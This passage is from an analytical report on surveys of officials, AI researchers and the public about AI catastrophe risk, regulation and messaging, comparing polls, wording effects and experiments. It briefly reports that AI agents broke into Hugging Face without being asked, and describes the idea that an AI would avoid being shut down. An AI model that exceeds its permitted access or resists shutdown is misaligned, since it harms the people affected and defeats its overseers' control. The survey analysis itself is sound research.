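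IST's sample can't be as skewed as that audience, because about a third of the people it invited took part. About 29 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If all 239 people who didn't take part would have given a lower chance, the share among everyone invited would be 8% instead of 26%. Even under that extreme assumption, the minority would be large enough for an agency to notice. This calculation doesn't cover officials whom IST's staff did not know.

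The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, paid for the survey and had an interest in its outcome. Its funding could not make respondents give higher estimates on a confidential form, but it could have influenced which subjects the questionnaire covered, who was willing to answer, and which results made the headlines. The report includes much that a campaigner would not have chosen, such as the low estimates of extinction risk and comments from respondents who thought AGI a useless idea for policy. Two of its four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions. The press release is much closer to advocacy, and in it the funder's representative calls the results a "wake up call", so the tables are a more reliable guide to the findings than the summaries.

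The method has two smaller weaknesses. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have given more respectable answers, but they are too few to change the overall results much.

The survey opened a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Respondents knew that AI could hack when asked to, but most could not have known that it had done so without being asked. Asking them the same questions again would show how much the break-in changed their minds.

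In its press release, IST also said that a strong consensus for mandatory regulation "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". That consensus comes only from the survey's cybersecurity section, where 93% of the 42 respondents wanted some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. A gap between private answers and public statements is plausible for serving officials, who would be contradicting the president if they said the same thing in public.

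### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier surveys that, unlike IST's, used random samples. They covered elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, 524 officials answered. A year later, 504 answered the same questions.

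| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. A change in the mix of parties doesn't explain the rise either, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues can't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, since that year also saw the release of GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause, among other things.

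Democrats and Republicans expected AI to have similar effects but differed more over what government should do about it. In terms of the expected-loss rule, they seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about whether regulation works and what it costs. That may help explain how Republican politicians could later favor light regulation while still worrying about AI.

These results are a baseline for general concern about AI. Of the officials surveyed, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. The item closest to catastrophe was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. Their support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that they believed humans could lose control of AI. Most thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make any.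 Officials with no decision to make can support regulation without having to act on it, unlike the state legislators who later voted on frontier models.

### AI researchers and the 5% median

AI researchers don't need to win votes, though some have careers and shares that depend on AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them repeatedly, including 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the later survey. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people.

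When researchers were asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. In a separate question, researchers divided 100% among possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that could outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, reports that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. It cites this figure as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field", but 38% is a minority, although far too large a one to call a fringe. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range of 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

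Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to fill in the 2023 questionnaire after reading it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. His objection is a fair criticism of the 38% figure, which depends on that assumption, but it weakens the 5% median less, because that question did not include it.

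A second worry is that researchers alarmed about AI were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". She adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so sceptics did not abandon it when extinction came up. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

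That last check is persuasive evidence against the charge that campaigners produced the result. It also shows that some respondents gave their numbers little thought. Someone who has never considered a question and wants to express "unlikely but possible" may well write 5% when 0.5% would have done equally well, yet the two figures are very different for policy. Grace says the forecasts are rough and are a reason to investigate. Since 85% of the researchers she contacted did not reply, nobody can rule out bias completely.

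The survey is also old. According to AI Impacts, researchers' forecasts for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier between 2022 and 2023, depending on the question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote the FAQ.

### How 3% and 38% can both be true

A larger survey seemed to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate, which they thought a few powerful voices dominated, reflected the field. Nature's news briefing covered early results in 2025. The finding that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry drew attention.

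For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read 3,718 replies from researchers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted them by topic. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of replies mentioned existential risk, while 4.0% concerned keeping AI under control or aligned with human values, and 1.0% concerned humanity losing power to machines. Some replies fell under several topics, so at most 8.4% were about at least one of these last three topics.

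Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. The result would counter a claim that researchers think about little besides extinction, but it does not conflict with AI Impacts' figures, because the two teams asked about different things.

Suppose the same 100 researchers answer both questionnaires, and 38 of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. When asked what worries them most, 35 of those 38 choose something they consider nearly certain or already under way, such as fraud or misinformation. The other three choose extinction, and none of the remaining 62 researchers do. One team would then be correct to report that 38% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction, and the other would be correct to report that 3% worry about it most.

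The open question measures what comes to mind for respondents, not everything they believe, so the 93% who did not name jobs, as 7.1% did, may still expect some people to lose work.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts and American voters to rate the likelihood of AI risks separately from their impact. The experts rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging, and the voters ranked them the same way. Only 118 of the 8,000 experts the team contacted completed the survey, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

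Ranking dangers by probability multiplied by harm would put extinction first even at a 5% probability. Judging by the 3% figure, most researchers either choose their concerns in some other way or do not fully believe their own 5% estimate.

The UCL survey has its own weaknesses. The answers date from summer 2024. Grace, who ran a rival survey, points out that only 4% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part, compared with 15% of those she invited. Karanam acknowledges that sorting free-text answers involves judgement. But even if the team had missed half the replies about extinction, the topic would still have ranked below misinformation.

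### Catastrophe by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the newest large study of experts, a Delphi study from late 2025 in which participants answered in several rounds and could revise their views after seeing what the others said. The 272 participants rated 24 risks. They thought 18 had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical measures to reduce the risks, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

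These figures are much higher than IST's, partly because they use a broader definition of catastrophe. An outcome counted if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas IST asked about more than 10 million deaths. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a bad cyberattack or a market crash could qualify.

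The estimates also look odd when combined. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each have a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is about 89%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but most participants probably did not expect a catastrophe within five years. People who rate risks one at a time tend not to check the total. The study is better evidence of which risks experts rank highest than of how likely any of them is. Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top in both this study and IST's survey.

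### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine common claims. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always turn them off. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

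The clusters overlapped. Overall, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. They evidently thought that the danger is exaggerated but still deserves attention, a view many officials share.

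Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, or had heard only the name. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. But people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so the lack of concern may have come first. The sample also included safety researchers recruited through a fellowship on AI risk, who were bound to be both worried and well read. Only 10% of those Field contacted replied. In Grace's much larger survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer as the whole sample.

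Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at arguments instead of questionnaires. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme popular with technologists, and used several language models to break each guest's case about AI into its premises. They then paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk, over 9,000 pairs in all, and traced each disagreement back to its root. The roots were of five kinds:

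- causes, or what leads to what (40%)
- forecasts (26%)
- current facts (19%)
- values (11%)
- definitions (the remaining 4% or so).

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks many good systems will keep the bad ones in check, much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, and that a failure would leave no second chance. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake, and evidence could in principle bear on both questions.

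Values mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions, where people with the same facts disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. So the method can detect conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project that brought together experts with opposing views on AI risk for months. Their views hardly converged, but the organisers likewise traced the dispute mainly to disagreements about causes and forecasts.

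The podcast's guests are not typical of experts, let alone of officials, and the same interviewer, who likes technical argument, questioned them all. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later step of sorting disagreements into kinds. Guests also leave values unstated more often than facts. The models were meant to infer what guests left unstated, but may have missed some of it.

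Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so the debate about whether AI will destroy it depends on predictions. Officials also have to decide how much risk is worth taking, which depends on values too. IST's respondents differed widely on this, with 35% willing to accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe for the sake of American leadership and 12% willing to accept 20% or more. Better evidence about AI might bring their forecasts closer together, but it would not settle how many lives to risk for an advantage over China.

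## What the public thinks, and what changes when the wording does

In polls, most Americans say AI is moving too fast, and many would support very strict laws, yet AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 midterms. Separating three questions makes these findings easier to reconcile. They are whether people think AI is dangerous (belief), what they would want done about it (policy support), and how high they rank it against other issues (salience).

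### Expecting extinction and ranking other issues higher

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

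About 810 voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and about 60 of them (7%) put AI in their top two issues. So did about 120 of the other 2,200 voters (5% to 6%). Expecting extinction therefore made very little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. These counts are calculated from percentages the magazine had rounded, so the real gap could be several points wider or could run the other way. Even with the largest possible rounding error, almost nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher.

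It is still too strong to say that voters don't care about AI. They could name only two issues, so these figures count someone who would have ranked AI third the same as someone who never thinks about it.

A voter could expect extinction and still rank other issues higher for several reasons. Some voters may not have had a view until the pollster asked for one. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that ran its own poll soon after the pause letter, worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions" on a subject that was new to most people. Others may expect extinction but feel powerless to prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films in an interview for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In the expected-loss rule, someone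 like him may put p high and r close to zero, so he would see no point in voting on the issue.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

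The Argument's analysts think the danger will seem theoretical until it affects people's own lives. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular before it happened, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. For most industries, the voters in Jain's poll opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

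The poll closed seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may have become more important to voters since. But the break-in didn't noticeably harm ordinary voters, and candidates that autumn talked far more about data centres and living costs than about AI catastrophe.

Older polls also found that AI was not among the public's main worries. In April 2023, 72% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in AI policy, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

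People readily agree that others should make AI a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the Center for AI Safety's sentence about making extinction risk a global priority in July 2023, 70% agreed. The Argument's 6% comes from a different year and a different question, but the gap is probably mainly due to that question making people choose.

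### From 4% to 63%

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. The 2023 figures below come from Rethink Priorities, which also summarised a YouGov poll from the same spring. The highest figure comes from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
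| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | YouGov, spring 2023 | 44% |
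| Somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race | YouGov, spring 2023 | 46% |
| Fear that AI could end humanity | Reported September 2026 | 63% |

The five figures from 2023 run from 4% to 46%, although pollsters collected them within weeks of each other. Public opinion can't have changed that much in that time, so most of the spread must come from the questions. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may be very concerned about it and still correctly deny that it is likely. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. When pollsters ask for the single most likely cause of extinction, AI scores low because 42% of people choose nuclear war. AI also scored low when researchers were asked for their greatest worry.

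These figures therefore can't show whether the fear has grown. It seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2026 if you compare YouGov's 44% with The Argument's 27%, but to have risen if you start from Rethink Priorities' 22%.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compares British adults' answers to the same question in October 2023 and June 2026. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. The 2026 survey covered 2,055 people. If the earlier one was about as large, chance could produce a difference of up to three points, so the shift is probably real but small. The question was also about AI in general, and people may see more risks because of privacy or jobs rather than extinction.

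### What voters say they would support

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. They came from a panel that NORC recruits at random, which makes the results more reliable than those of most online polls. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About a quarter were happy with the pace.

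Roughly eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only about half said so of promoting innovation. Slightly fewer said so of competing with China, President Trump's main argument against restraint, which rated lowest of the six priorities. The poll doesn't show whether voters would give up the American lead for safety, because respondents rated each priority separately and never had to choose. "Human control" is also vague enough to cover both stopping a superintelligence and having a person decide who gets a loan.

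Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Common Dreams reported in September that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.

The table compares the parties on this and two other questions. The figures on strict regulation come from a 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

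| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Government should regulate AI strictly (UMass Amherst, 2025) | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Support for the Sanders and Casar bill (Data for Progress, 2026) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |

A majority of Republicans took the cautious side each time. The Massachusetts pollsters also said that party made no significant difference once they had controlled for age, education, ideology and other factors. But ideology and party overlap so much that controlling for one is bound to remove most of the effect of the other.

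Oddly, the smallest gap is on the strictest measure, which two left-wing politicians proposed. The question may not have named them, which could explain the small gap, but Common Dreams did not print the wording. In a real campaign, voters would hear that Sanders wrote the bill and Trump opposed it, and Republican support would probably fall.

Other polls from 2026 point in the same direction, though their figures differ. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in July for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that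 half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll. Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### How a question can raise support

Common Dreams summarised the aims of the Sanders and Casar bill but not the drawbacks it might have, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. A pollster working for an AI company could describe only the drawbacks and would surely find less support for the bill.

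The best evidence of how much such wording matters comes from 2023 polling on the proposed pause in AI development. YouGov asked Americans about the pause in three ways and found 58–61% in favour. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. When Rethink Priorities said only that "some" leaders had signed and added that others disagreed, 51% were in favour and 25% opposed.

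The friendlier wording may not explain all of the seven-to-ten-point gap, because the two polls came from different firms with different samples, and YouGov still found 60% support for a version that included an argument against the pause. When pollsters asked nearly identical questions about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, Monmouth University found 55% in favour in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April. The choice of pollster, or three months of news about AI, can evidently affect results as much as the wording does.

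The gap was larger when Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked whether AI would do more good or harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Monmouth's description may have made people imagine a hostile machine, though Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options.

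If favourable wording added ten points to the Data for Progress result, true support for the bill would be 58%, still a majority. The poll is therefore decent evidence that most voters like the idea when they first hear it, but it does little to show that they would still like it after six months of advertisements from both sides.

Statements that people can only agree or disagree with are even easier to bias. In a survey of 1,928 British adults in late 2025, described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that slowed things down. This wording encourages agreement because few people will defend unsafe products. Taken literally, the statement would also keep nearly every AI product off the market, including chatbots that many of the 89% presumably use.

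Some researchers brief people before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told its respondents that people had used AI to create misinformation, make convincing fake videos and steal private data. A briefing gives people something to base an answer on, so it can help show what an informed public might want. But people who have just read a list of harms no longer resemble typical voters, and their answers depend heavily on who wrote the list.

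### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

To prove that wording changed anyone's mind, researchers have to randomly assign people to different wordings instead of comparing polls, so that the groups differ only in what they read. The largest such experiments tested the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants saw five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw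 none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in the quality of the prose.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

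| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction stories distracted people from present harms. That drop, of 0.42 in May, came very close to significance (adjusted p = 0.051), so the article's title slightly overstates the results. But it did not recur in June, in a larger sample. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report for June implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If reading about extinction does make people take present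 harms less seriously, the effect is therefore tiny on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Hoes doesn't seem to have been hoping for a result that favored the doomers, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it on social media. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious, but points out that any bias she had ran against the finding.

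The experiments are weaker evidence against the version of the objection that AI-ethics critics care about most, that institutions will be distracted. A participant can rate both dangers at nine out of ten, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody knows whether months of alarming coverage would distract people from present harms, though five headlines did not.

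### What makes people willing to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. Extinction came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues aren't quite right when they say in their summary that it was the weakest "across all demographics".

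Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, so it is a better guide to priorities than a set of ratings. But the scores are only relative. Everyone in the study saw messages, so there is no way to tell whether the winning message would have persuaded anyone to write a letter, or whether the losing one would have put anyone off. Three messages per theme is also very few. One odd line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a clumsy sentence could have done the same for extinction.

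A British trial got a similar result by a different method. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, registered the trial's design in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. It reported the trial in March 2026. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's earlier funding proposal, described a smaller trial with eight experimental conditions and about 1,600 participants across Britain and the United States.

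| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the strongest result. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, and the gaps in raw willingness may be much smaller than they look. Unlike most surveys, the trial also measured some real behaviour, as over a quarter of participants went on to sign a petition for AI regulation. But signing at the end of a questionnaire takes far less effort than going to a town meeting.

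The two studies differ on what works best, partly because they offered different choices. American respondents, for example, saw nothing about the environment. Both studies found that raising extinction works badly, a result neither team had an obvious wish to find. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, and that they expected others in AI safety to find the result counterintuitive.

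Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction is a weak message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they haven't experienced. They admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. One apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of their own cities. If they are right, extinction is a weak message mainly because nothing like it has happened yet, and a visible disaster could change that quickly.

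Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children and use the public pressure to get general safety rules, such as independent audits and testing before release. The plan is reasonable for rules that address both these concerns and catastrophic risks. But a public angry about chatbots and teenagers may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about bioweapons. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at that point.

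### An hour with a doomer

A message that fails as a slogan might still persuade people who hear the whole argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections and inviting him to elaborate, and the audience asked questions at the end. Attendees answered the same survey questions before and after the event, including how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

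*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Nine of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

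The study had no control group, so the arguments may not account for all of the six-point rise. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if the unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Attendees reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those it impressed most may have felt they had known very little. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Nobody went back a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

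Even so, the pattern is plausible. It resembles ControlAI's report that nearly half of the British politicians it met signed its statement afterward. In both cases people had chosen to come and had plenty of time to listen, unlike voters who see one sentence on a screen. Warnings about extinction may therefore work fairly well in a briefing but poorly as a slogan.

### The words nobody has tested

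Officials have mostly avoided the extinction argument, and these results suggest they were right to do so if the aim was to reach the public. Kamala Harris's speech about a cancelled health plan and a young father in prison was closer to what moves people in experiments. Sanders and Casar took more of a risk by emphasizing inequality and extinction, which were both weak themes in the American message test. In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presented their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. When they unveiled it three weeks later, the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quoted a warning that superintelligence "Could Kill Countless Numbers of People". Two thirds of likely voters still said they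 supported the bill, which is possible because telling a pollster you support something requires much less than acting on it.

Officials rely most on the national security framing, which researchers have hardly tested. The closest test used messages about weapons of mass destruction, which did moderately well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits the Trump administration's readiness to act on hacking while dismissing the risk of extinction. But those messages changed the danger as well as the framing, so they don't show how people respond when a politician describes the same danger, such as loss of control, as a security problem instead of a threat to humanity.

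Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the effect of the word "doomer". Accelerationists and the officials who disclaim the label apparently both think it discredits people, but neither group has evidence. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing everyone the same warning, telling half of them that it came from "an AI doomer" and the other half that it came from "an AI safety researcher", and comparing how many in each group believed it.

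None of these studies recruited officials, who have staff to brief them and usually know their party's position. A label that puts off voters may therefore have no effect on a senator, or a much larger one. Campaigners are well placed to test this. ControlAI already writes to hundreds of parliamentarians, and could send half of them a letter about extinction and the other half a letter about cyberattacks, then compare how many in each group agree to a meeting.
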